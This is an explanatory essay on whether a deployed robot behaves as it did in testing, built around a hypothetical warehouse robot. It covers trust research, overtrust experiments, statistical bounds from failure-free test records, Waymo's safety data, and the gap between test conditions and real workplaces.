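# Whether a deployed robot behaves as it did when it was tested

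## What it means for a deployed robot to match its tested specification

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. Robots have long welded car bodies behind fences, and they now also carry goods down aisles where people walk and lift patients in hospitals. A manufacturer normally tests a robot before selling it and gives the results to the buyer, who then tends to assume that the robot will behave in service as it did in testing. Regulators who approve the robot and bystanders who step in front of it assume much the same, though the bystanders generally haven't seen any test results.

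A robot's specification is a written statement of what the robot must and must not do, and under which conditions. These operating conditions are the places, loads, people, speeds and weather that the maker specifies for the robot. A deployed robot matches its tested specification if it follows the specification in service, across the whole range of its operating conditions, as it did in the tests.

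A hypothetical warehouse robot carries goods along aisles where people also work. It moves at up to 1.5 metres per second (m/s), and its specification requires it to stop before touching a person. In the maker's tests, people got in its way 3,000 times, and it never touched anyone. The warehouse expects 200 such encounters a day, so the tests covered as many encounters as it expects in 15 days.

### Four claims in one assumption

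A buyer who accepts the robot on the strength of that record makes four assumptions. The first is that 3,000 encounters without contact are enough to show that contact will be acceptably rare. The second is that the tests resemble actual use. The people in the test hall may have walked upright across a clean, well-lit floor, while warehouse staff crouch at low shelves and step out from behind pallets. The third is that the robot on the loading dock has the same hardware, software and settings as the robot that passed. The fourth is that this will still be true in a year, after repairs, wear and software updates.

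These claims can fail separately. A maker may test a robot in a million well-chosen encounters and then ship a different version of the software. An exact copy of the tested machine may be used in a building quite unlike the test hall. More testing would fix neither problem, so someone judging the robot needs separate evidence for each claim.

### The parts of the robot, and one requirement followed through them

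The warehouse robot detects people with sensors such as a camera and a laser scanner that measures distances. Its controller is the software that turns sensor readings into commands to the motors. Engineers may write the controller's rules by hand, or the controller may be learned, which means that its behaviour comes from training on data and is stored as numerical weights. Firmware sits beneath the controller. It is the software stored in a device that starts the device and runs its hardware, and the scanner and the motor drives often have their own. The motors and brakes produce the motion. A network link connects the robot to the warehouse's computers, and the maker's update service sends new software over that link. Buyers easily overlook the link and the update service, which play no part in stopping the robot in front of a person, but people can use them remotely to change the parts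 that do.

The warehouse wants nobody hurt, but the specification narrows this to "stop before touching a person". A robot can meet that requirement and still hurt someone, for example by braking so hard that its load falls on their foot. The requirement also doesn't cover a person who walks into the robot after it has stopped.

A programmer then turns the sentence into source code, the human-readable text of the program. She needs to know the distance at which the robot must begin to react. The stopping distance is d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t the delay between detection and braking, and a the deceleration. Suppose the delay is 0.2 seconds and the brakes slow the robot by 1.5 m/s every second. At its full speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot covers 0.30 m during the delay and 0.75 m while braking, or 1.05 m in all. The programmer adds a margin and writes 1.2 m. She may make a mistake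 in the arithmetic or in the rule that uses the result. A learned controller may have no such line to inspect, because training produces the distance at which the robot reacts and no one writes it down.

A compiler translates the source code into machine instructions, the maker's build system combines these with code from other suppliers, and an installer copies the result to the robot with a settings file. Someone may mistakenly pick last month's version, or a settings file for a lighter model that brakes faster. Even if the source code is correct, inspecting it would not reveal either mistake.

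The last step is from the installed program to physical motion. If dust on the floor and a heavy load reduce the deceleration to 1.0 m/s², the braking distance grows to about 1.13 m and the total stopping distance to about 1.43 m. The controller still reacts at 1.2 m, as it did in the tests, so the robot is moving at roughly 0.7 m/s when it reaches a person standing in its path. This happens even though the software is unchanged and every instruction has run as its programmer intended.

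### Testing, verification and validation

Testing means running the robot, or a part or simulation of it, under chosen conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, whether by test, analysis or proof. The 3,000 encounters are verification by test, and the stopping-distance calculation above is a small piece of verification by analysis. Validation means checking that the specification and the system serve people's actual purpose. The falling load is a failure of validation, and more encounters of the same kind would not reveal it if the testers recorded only whether the robot touched anyone.

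A buyer who sees the word "verified" on a data sheet needs to know which specification the robot was verified against. If the maker verified it for dry floors and loads under 100 kilograms, the verification does not cover wet floors, however thorough it was.

### Trust and what it rests on

A buyer rarely repeats any of these checks personally and so has to trust somebody or something. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2020) define trusting an AI model as believing that it will keep to some contract and accepting being vulnerable if it does not. The contract may be explicit or implicit, but they insist that any discussion of trust must spell it out. They call a model trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. For a robot, the natural contract is the specification.

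People can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or distrust one that is. The paper calls trust warranted when it is caused by the system being trustworthy in the respect relied on. Its example is a model with a polished screen interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because well-funded projects tend to produce both. But a user whose confidence comes from the interface would remain just as confident if the model got worse, so that confidence is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good and the user is never disappointed. The same is true of a warehouse manager whose confidence comes from the robot's solid build and reassuring blue light.

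Warranted trust has two sources in this account. Intrinsic trust rests on how the robot is built and how it chooses its actions. A person must understand the actual process and find that it matches what a sound process should look like, so an explanation that a layman can follow but cannot judge does not produce intrinsic trust. Extrinsic trust rests on observed behaviour, such as test results or a service record. Jacovi and Miller describe it as, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme. They list three assumptions behind any evaluation with data: the data represent the situation they came from, that situation does not change much over time, and a good score implies the ability to keep the contract. Testers can aim a test set at one requirement, but its cases do not occur in the proportions of real use. Service records have those proportions, but nobody controls which situations they include.

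The account must be extended to cover a whole robot. It concerns a single AI model to which an individual user attributes something like intent, and it suggests that trust in other automation may be better described as reliance. A company buying warehouse robots is probably relying on them, though it needs the same evidence either way. More importantly, a robot is an assembly of parts. An engineer may have intrinsic grounds for trusting a brake that springs shut when the power fails, because she understands the spring, but she may have only test results for the learned controller that detects people. Both parts must work for the robot to stop in time, so her confidence in the brake cannot make up for doubts about the controller.

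The list of three assumptions omits a fourth, that the system evaluated is the system in use. This hardly needs stating for a model that researchers test and run on the same computer. But a robot reaches its user through a factory, an installer and an update service, so the assumption needs its own evidence. Intrinsic trust depends on this assumption just as much, because reading source code supports trust only in robots that run that code.

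A robot can break its contract because a part wears out or a programmer made a mistake, or because someone sabotages it or breaks into its software. Anyone who relies on a robot that others can reach therefore also relies on its security, which may have little connection with how well it does its job. The 3,000 encounters give the buyer evidence about the scanner, the controller and the brakes, but almost none about malware, since no one in the test hall was trying to make the robot fail.

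Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, draws on management literature that divides trust into competence (skills, reliability, experience) and integrity (motives, honesty, character). Competence applies easily to robots, but it is unclear what honesty would mean for one. Devitt suggests that integrity may be required of the engineers, designers and company representatives, and is perhaps not crucial for the machine, so long as those people report its technical specifications honestly to experts such as regulators.

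This seems right here, and it helps to sort the four claims. Test results are evidence of competence, but a buyer often has to take the maker's word that the delivered robot is the tested one and that updates will not change it without notice. Devitt also cites research in which people extend judgments of integrity across a whole relationship but limit judgments of competence to one domain, which is sensible in this case. A robot's failure to detect a glass door is evidence of a problem with glass, but a maker who misreports the software version under test gives the buyer reason to doubt the rest of the paperwork.

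### How readily people make the assumption

Researchers use "overtrust" to mean expecting more of a robot than it can do. In *Overtrusting robots* (2021), Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues distinguish this from complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that needs watching. Two experiments have done the most to show that people overtrust robots.

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, tested whether a robot's mistakes make people less willing to do what it asks. A follow-up paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, describes the set-up. Forty people, aged 19 to 60, came one at a time to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot received them. It worked properly for some participants, but for the others it carried out their selections wrongly and sometimes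 drove in the wrong direction. The robot then made four odd requests: to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, to pour orange juice into a plant, to pick up the friend's laptop, and to log in with a password the robot supplied.

Participants who had met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but they complied with its requests about as readily as the others did. Compliance did depend on the kind of request, particularly on whether its effects could be undone. When the researchers asked for reasons, 26 of the 40 participants gave answers that amounted to following orders without reflection. One participant, who had no test report, explained that "you trust the robot has been programmed appropriately", which is very close to the buyer's assumption.

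A year later Robinette, Li and Allen worked with Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner on *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), in which each participant followed a robot in an ordinary task and then had to decide whether to follow it in an apparent fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the staging. A hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led the volunteer to a conference room. In some runs it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot, now lit in red, was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway they had come in through.

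All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes before. The team also ran smaller trials with other failures. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) quotes Robinette's count for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. The smaller trials therefore had 16 participants, of whom 11 followed the robot. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most participants did not leave by the safe route they already knew.

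The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. The researchers' own results cast some doubt on the second option, because an experimenter told several participants that the robot had broken down, and some still followed it in the emergency.

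Jacovi and Miller propose assessing how much trust is warranted by measuring trust, changing the system's real trustworthiness, and measuring trust again. Both experiments come close to this, although they mostly compare groups of people instead of measuring the same people twice. In the Hertfordshire house, participants' opinions changed with the robot's performance, but their behaviour hardly did. In the smoke-filled corridor, behaviour did not change at all. That result calls for caution, because a robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room may still be able to find the fire exit, so its earlier errors were only indirect evidence of whether it could lead people out.

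A later result suggests the opposite. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) reports a virtual version of the evacuation, with remote participants, that Wagner ran with his colleague Nayyar. Some participants saw the robot make mistakes beforehand, and some saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. Either a single robot led the participant all the way to the exit, or stationary robots directed the participant from one robot to the next. The percentages are the shares of participants who followed the robots' guidance.

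| What the participant had seen | One robot leads to the exit | Robots hand the person on |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

Here a robot's mistake did make people less likely to follow it, by 15 percentage points when one robot led the way and no crowd was present, but the behaviour of other people had a larger effect. People therefore do not obey robots in every situation. It is hard to know how much of the contrast with the original finding comes from the setting, since someone at a computer has no smoke to escape from, and Wagner writes that physical experiments meant to confirm his group's simulations gave mixed results. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), Wagner still holds that people tend to overtrust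 robots, while *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, acknowledges that the earlier work left many factors unexplored.

Laboratory experiments may not measure trust in robots well. Flook, Shrinah and colleagues raised this doubt in *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust* after running two such experiments with 160 participants in total, in which robot errors had only a weak effect on trust and the kind of error made no significant difference. Salem and colleagues worry that participants may feel safe simply because a university is in charge, and eight of their 40 participants mentioned that they were taking part in an experiment. Warehouse staff could well assume, in the same way, that management would not have let a dangerous robot onto the floor.

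None of these experiments studied buyers or people walking in front of a moving machine, so they support only a modest inference about the warehouse. The staff's ease around the robot is poor evidence that it will stop. Their ease may even make the tests less relevant if, after a few weeks without incident, they start crossing the robot's path at distances nobody tested.

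## How much the test results prove

The maker of the warehouse robot recorded no contacts in 3,000 encounters. A robot that touches a person once in every 10,000 encounters would produce the same record about three times in four, so the simplest estimate of the contact rate, zero, is unreliable. It makes more sense to ask how high the true rate could be before a record of no contacts would be surprising.

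### A bound from a clean record

If the robot has probability p of touching the person in any one encounter, and the encounters do not influence one another, it avoids contact in n encounters in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A robot that touched people in 1% of encounters would have less than one chance in a trillion of avoiding contact in 3,000 encounters, so the maker's record rules that rate out for practical purposes. Ruling out lower rates requires a cut-off for how improbable the record must be, and statisticians commonly choose 5%.

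Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1%. At 200 encounters a day, or 73,000 a year, a robot at the bound would touch someone about 73 times a year. The real robot may touch people far less often, but the tests do not show that. To support a claim of fewer than one contact a year, the bound on p has to be below 1/73,000, which takes about 219,000 encounters without contact. One robot in this warehouse would need three years to reach that number.

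The "95% confidence" attached to such a bound means that if the true rate were 0.1%, only one test campaign in 20 would come out clean. It is often misread as a 95% chance that this particular robot's rate is below 0.1%, but that chance also depends on how good such robots tend to be. The 95% level is a convention. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and the maker's record leaves up to 112 contacts a year possible. At 50%, it becomes 0.7, and the limit falls to 17 contacts. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study of driverless cars, mentions that the automotive industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, so a buyer should check the level before comparing two makers' claims.

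### When the record contains failures

Suppose the robot had touched two people in the 3,000 encounters. The bound is then the value of p at which two or fewer contacts would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) + [n(n − 1)/2]p²(1 − p)^(n−2) = 0.05

The terms on the left are the probabilities of no contact, one contact and two contacts. For k contacts the sum has k + 1 terms, and a computer solves the equation for p. When n is large, the answer is again a fixed number divided by n.

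| Contacts in 3,000 encounters | Bound on p | Contacts a year at the bound | Encounters needed to support fewer than one a year, with this many contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n = 0.10% | 73 | 219,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n = 0.16% | 115 | 346,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n = 0.21% | 153 | 460,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n = 0.26% | 189 | 566,000 |

Two contacts therefore roughly double the bound, to 153 contacts a year. The observed rate of two in 3,000 would mean about 49 a year, and a seller might well advertise that figure instead.

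A maker who sees a contact will normally look for the cause, fix it and start counting again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix may achieve nothing or introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in it is to run the repaired software for a long time without trouble. Restarting the count also lets a maker keep testing until the robot passes by chance. A robot whose true contact rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 encounters at the first attempt. If its maker starts again after every contact, with fixes that change nothing, the robot will complete 3,000 clean encounters in a row after about 19,000 encounters on average. A buyer who sees only the last 3,000 would calculate the same bound as for an honest first attempt, and so has good reason to ask for the log of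 every test campaign, including the abandoned ones.

### Rare failures and the limits of testing

One contact a year is roughly one in 10,000 hours for a robot that works around the clock. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10 million hours "moderate reliability". The warehouse's target falls in that range, and testing for it is expensive but possible. A target for serious injuries is much harder to test. If a company runs 1,000 of these robots and wants fewer than one serious injury in ten years across the fleet, the rate must be below about one in 88 million hours. To support that rate, a record with no serious injuries would have to cover 30,000 robot-years.

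Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made the same point about software whose failure can kill. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

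Extrapolating the falling failure rate as engineers fix bugs does not remove the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, a program that handles ten inputs a second would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain cause failures ever more rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

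Running tests faster than real time partly solves this problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with only one input a day could reach their target in 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubt that this helps real-time controllers, which handle ten or more inputs a second. But the warehouse has only 200 encounters a day, and a fast simulator might run 219,000 of them over a weekend. The value of the results would then depend on whether the simulated people and floors resemble the real ones, which is a question about test conditions.

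Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an observer should expect from a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assume that the failure rate is constant and that the observer knows nothing else about the system. The probability that it survives a further time t is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so the observer should give even odds on another failure-free period as long as the first. If we count encounters instead of hours, a robot that has completed 3,000 without a failure has even odds of getting through its first 15 days in the warehouse without one, and about a 4% chance of getting through the first year. Even after 219,000 failure-free encounters, the chance of a failure-free year is only 75%. Littlewood and Strigini concede that these figures depend on how the observer's ignorance is represented, but they point out that disputing this choice cannot close a gap of several orders of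 magnitude.

Kalra and Paddock applied the clean-record formula to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one.

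Those are the easier cases because they assume no failures. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet really is 20% better than human drivers, a study needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". They also observe that as the cars improve, their safety becomes harder to measure because there are fewer failures to count.

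### What evidence from before the tests can add

All of these calculations use only the test results, but an engineer who has studied the robot's design knows more about how likely it is to fail. Bayesian statistics can use that knowledge. It starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before testing, and updates it with the results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) criticizes earlier mileage calculations for leaving out everything known before the cars reached the road, which could be a substantial loss if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety.

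Few engineers can honestly state a complete prior, though. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. An engineer might say only that she is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The analyst then finds the prior that fits this statement and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion, and reports that conclusion.

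The method is easy to try on the warehouse robot. The target is a rate below 1/73,000, or one contact a year. Suppose that before any tests an engineer is 90% confident that the robot is ten times better than that, with at most one contact in ten years. The most pessimistic prior that fits her statement puts 90% of the probability at exactly one contact in ten years and the other 10% just above one a year. After n clean encounters, the confidence that the target is met is:

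0.9(1 − ε)^n / [0.9(1 − ε)^n + 0.1(1 − b)^n]

where ε = 1/730,000 and b = 1/73,000. This reaches 95% after about 61,000 clean encounters, a little over a quarter of the 219,000 needed without the prior. If she is only 50% confident at the start, it takes about 239,000, so a weak prior saves nothing here.

By the same formula, 3,000 clean encounters in the maker's own tests raise the engineer's 90% only to 90.3%. A buyer who accepts the robot on those grounds is relying almost entirely on what she believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem in 1993. If a system must have a median time to failure of a million hours but is tested for only a thousand, they wrote, the assessor essentially has to believe the million-hour figure from the start, and that belief needs a scientific foundation.

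In other branches of engineering, confidence in a design often rests on simplicity, small changes to trusted predecessors, and safety margins. A bridge that holds twice its rated load will probably hold the rated load. Littlewood and Strigini accept the first two for software to a limited extent, but software generally lacks the smooth relation between stress and failure that makes margins work. They also knew of no measure of how similar two programs are, so nobody could say how much one product's good record should count towards confidence in the next.

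A maker's track record gives less support than one might expect. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion and sees a development method succeed n times out of n should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight earlier robots that all achieved one contact in ten years would just justify the engineer's 90% for a ninth, provided that it is the same kind of product. Each of the eight would also need to have demonstrated that rate, which takes 2.2 million clean encounters by the rule of three. A long-established maker with thousands of similar machines in service could have such data, but a start-up with its first robot could not.

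The Bayesian reply is therefore sound, but only if the engineer has good grounds for the prior confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the necessary road testing to a feasible amount, but this does not settle where that confidence comes from. The evidence for it must be separate from the tests, or the engineer counts them twice, and it must concern the failure rate itself. For example, an engineer cannot tell from a proof that the braking program computes the right distance how often the scanner misses a person in a dark coat.

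Engineers can also use the same mathematics to put the robot into service gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited period ahead. A warehouse could start with one robot in one aisle and add more as encounters without a failure accumulate. This limits the harm if the engineer's belief is wrong, but it makes the people in the aisle part of the test.

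### What driverless cars have demonstrated

Driverless cars now offer the clearest public example of a long service record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo announced these results on 24 September 2026 and put the reductions at 82% and 95%.

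The method used for the robot's contacts can roughly check whether chance explains Waymo's results. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injury or worse, where human drivers would have had about 58. For three events, the upper bound on the rate is 7.8 divided by the number of miles, or about 0.03 per million miles, which is roughly a seventh of the human rate. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the difference. The evidence on injuries of any severity is based on even larger counts.

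The published data are not enough to show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, though they probably do. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which is close to Waymo's total, applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so if that category is complete, there were at most about three fatal crashes. With three, the upper bound on the rate is 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, well above the 1.09 deaths that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers. The two rates are not exactly comparable, because the first counts crashes and the second counts people, and Waymo's miles exclude freeways.

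Results from smaller samples within the record need the same care. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injury or worse in Atlanta, which its table shows as a 100% reduction. But its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

The record also has gaps that more miles of the same kind would not fill. It covers only surface streets in cities with little snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still do worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo compiles the comparison itself, though it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data for others to check. It also pools results from many software releases, and says it bases the decision to release a new version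 on a separate safety assessment. That is sensible, because earlier versions drove most of the 271.3 million miles.

### Trials of learned controllers

Researchers who build learned controllers for robot arms usually work with far smaller samples, commonly a few dozen trials per task, because somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. If a controller succeeds in 40 of 50 trials, its observed success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. For a rival that succeeds in 45 of 50, the interval is 78% to 97%. The second controller may be better, but 50 trials of each are too few to establish that. If the true success rates were 80% and 90%, researchers would need about 200 trials of each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

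Testers who run 20 trials, check the result, and run 20 more if it is unclear are more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. If they check ten times at even intervals, using the usual 5% significance level each time, two equally good controllers will appear to differ about 19% of the time. A sequential test avoids this problem by setting stricter thresholds in advance to account for the repeated checks. Testers can then stop early if one controller is clearly ahead and continue if the results are close. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) presents such a test for controllers that learn from human demonstrations, designed to stop after close to the smallest possible number of trials.

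Larger laboratories also use simulation to get more trials. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the Toyota Research Institute's large behaviour models, single controllers trained on many handling tasks, both on physical robots and in simulation. Evaluation has become a separate job in this research. A later study that drew on the institute's staff, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), credits five people with quality assurance of its evaluations. Such care matters because someone has to decide whether a half-folded shirt counts as a success, ideally without knowing which controller folded it.

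These methods suit research, which usually compares how often two controllers succeed at a task. They are not designed to estimate an upper limit on the rate of rare accidents. Fifty successes out of 50 would be an excellent result for a robot arm, but by the same arithmetic the failure rate could still be almost 6%. In the warehouse, that rate would mean about 12 contacts a day.

### The conditions on which every bound rests

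The formula (1 − p)^n multiplies the same probability by itself n times, which is valid only if the trials are independent. The 3,000 encounters might be 30 arrangements of person, pallet and aisle, each repeated 100 times. If the robot always does the same thing in the same arrangement, the maker has run only 30 informative trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 9.5%, or 19 contacts a day. A buyer can check this from a list of the test cases, which is among the most useful things to ask for.

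*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if no test ever fails, doubts about whether the tests are independent eventually undermine confidence in a reliability claim. A very long run without failures could mean that the system is reliable, but it could also mean that the tests keep repeating one lucky result. A few failures scattered among successes can help, because they are evidence that the tests do not simply repeat one another. With enough further testing, confidence can then approach certainty. If the failures occur in a row, much more testing is necessary.

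The trials must also resemble the conditions the robot will work in, because p is the probability of contact in the kind of encounter that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software reliability can only be stated for a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. The bound fails when somebody can choose the robot's input, as an attacker can with a hidden trigger, because the attacker can supply an input that would otherwise be rare.

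Finally, the system must stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. Researchers have tried to relax this rule, and according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recent work carries over evidence from before a change if there are grounds to believe the change was an improvement. Without such grounds, frequent updates keep the record short. If the maker updates the warehouse robot every month, each version meets about 6,000 people, and even after a month without contact, the true rate could still be about 36 contacts a year.

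## Whether the test conditions match the place of use

Any bound on the robot's contact rate applies only to encounters like those in the test hall. A warehouse has different floor surfaces, loads, lighting and people, so a robot can fail to stop there even when it runs the same program that passed the test.

### The stopping distance in two places

Suppose the maker gives the warehouse robot stronger brakes and reduces its protective distance, at which it starts to react to a person, from 1.2 m to 0.9 m so that it can work in narrower aisles. In the test hall, the robot moves at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 3 m/s every second. The formula d = vt + v²/(2a) gives 0.30 m of travel during the delay and 0.375 m of braking, so the robot stops after 0.675 m, with about 22 cm to spare.

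In the warehouse, the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and its brakes slow it at only 1.5 m/s². It travels 0.45 m before it starts to brake and another 0.75 m before it stops, or 1.20 m in all. If a person is standing 0.9 m away, it hits them at about 0.95 m/s, almost two-thirds of its full speed.

Smaller changes can also add up to a failure:

| Conditions | Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Stops within 0.9 m |
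|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test hall | 0.2 s | 3.0 m/s² | 0.675 m | Yes |
| Slower reaction only | 0.3 s | 3.0 m/s² | 0.825 m | Yes |
| Weaker braking only | 0.2 s | 2.0 m/s² | 0.86 m | Yes |
| Slower reaction and weaker braking | 0.3 s | 2.0 m/s² | 1.01 m | No |
| Warehouse | 0.3 s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.20 m | No |

A tester who changed one condition at a time might never see the robot fail.

To slow down at 3 m/s², a robot's wheels need a coefficient of friction with the floor of at least 0.31, and dust or water can reduce it below that. A heavier load reduces deceleration if the brakes are the limiting part, because the same force on twice the mass produces half the deceleration. Load matters much less if the wheels slip first, since friction grows with weight. Worn brake pads also reduce the braking force, and smooth tyres reduce grip.

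Poor light can also cause delay, because the controller may need several camera images before it detects a person. If the robot relies on cameras in the warehouse ceiling, their data must cross a network that may be busy. At full speed, the robot travels another 15 centimetres for every extra tenth of a second of delay.

The test subjects may also have stood still, whereas someone at the place of use may walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s. Even if the brakes and delay are the same as in the test hall, the robot takes 0.7 seconds to stop. In that time the person could cover 1.05 m, which is more than the whole protective distance. The person and the robot would collide while the robot was still moving at almost 1.2 m/s.

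### Doyle's catch

The maker usually chooses the test conditions, which makes a good result easier to get. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, observed that modern simulation and prototyping tools make it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". Safety researchers call this Doyle's catch. Few workplaces are so idealized, so a robot that succeeds in a demonstration must also be robust enough to handle the conditions where it will be used.

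Alderson and Doyle call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. By this definition, "our robot is robust" means little until the maker names the property and the disturbances. A more useful claim would be that the robot stops within 0.9 m whenever the floor and load allow at least 2.5 m/s² of braking and the delay is no more than 0.3 seconds. A tester can check that claim, and a buyer can compare its conditions with those at the loading dock.

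A system can be robust to one disturbance and fragile to another, and backup equipment doesn't always help. Alderson and Doyle cite the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, when software left over from the Ariane 4 crashed the main flight computer. The backup computer had failed moments earlier for the same reason. In the warehouse, a second laser scanner helps if the first one breaks, but not if dust settles on both.

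### Listing the conditions, sampling them and testing at the edges

Testing for the place of use starts with a list of operating conditions. The specification should contain one, but somebody also has to walk through the site and look for other conditions. In a warehouse, these might include a slope at the loading dock, afternoon sun through an open door, a corner with poor network signal, and staff who walk backwards while pulling trolleys. Each condition needs a measurable range, because a tester can't work out how much dust to spread from a description like "normal floor".

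Nobody can test every combination thoroughly. Six conditions with three levels each make 729 combinations, so 3,000 encounters would allow only about four per combination. Testers can instead cover every pair of levels from different conditions at least once, which takes fewer than 30 set-ups here. That would reveal the failure with a 0.3-second delay and 2.0 m/s² of braking, if those were among the levels. It could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are at particular levels.

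Testers should run extra tests at the edges of each range. Stopping distance grows as braking weakens and delay lengthens, so a robot that stops in time with the weakest permitted braking and the longest permitted delay will also stop in time under milder conditions. Detection is less predictable, so testers must also sample the middle of the range. A learned controller may, for example, detect people in bright light and in near darkness but miss them against a low sun. Testers should keep the edge tests separate from the 3,000 encounters, because the contact rate must be calculated from encounters in roughly the proportions of daily use.

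If the warehouse is harsher than the specification allows, the maker can change the robot or restrict its use. Limited to 1.2 m/s, the robot would stop in 0.84 m with the warehouse's delay and braking, so it could meet the buyer's requirement for people standing still.

The last part of the procedure is to record what the tests left out. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) does this unusually well for a robot that hands objects to people. Eight of the ten volunteers had experience in robotics, and all ten received clear instructions and practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. The researchers therefore reported a success rate within those constraints and treated the constraints as part of the evidence. The two volunteers without robotics experience succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, and the others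 in 72 of 80. The researchers found no significant effect of experience, but with only two newcomers they could easily have missed one.

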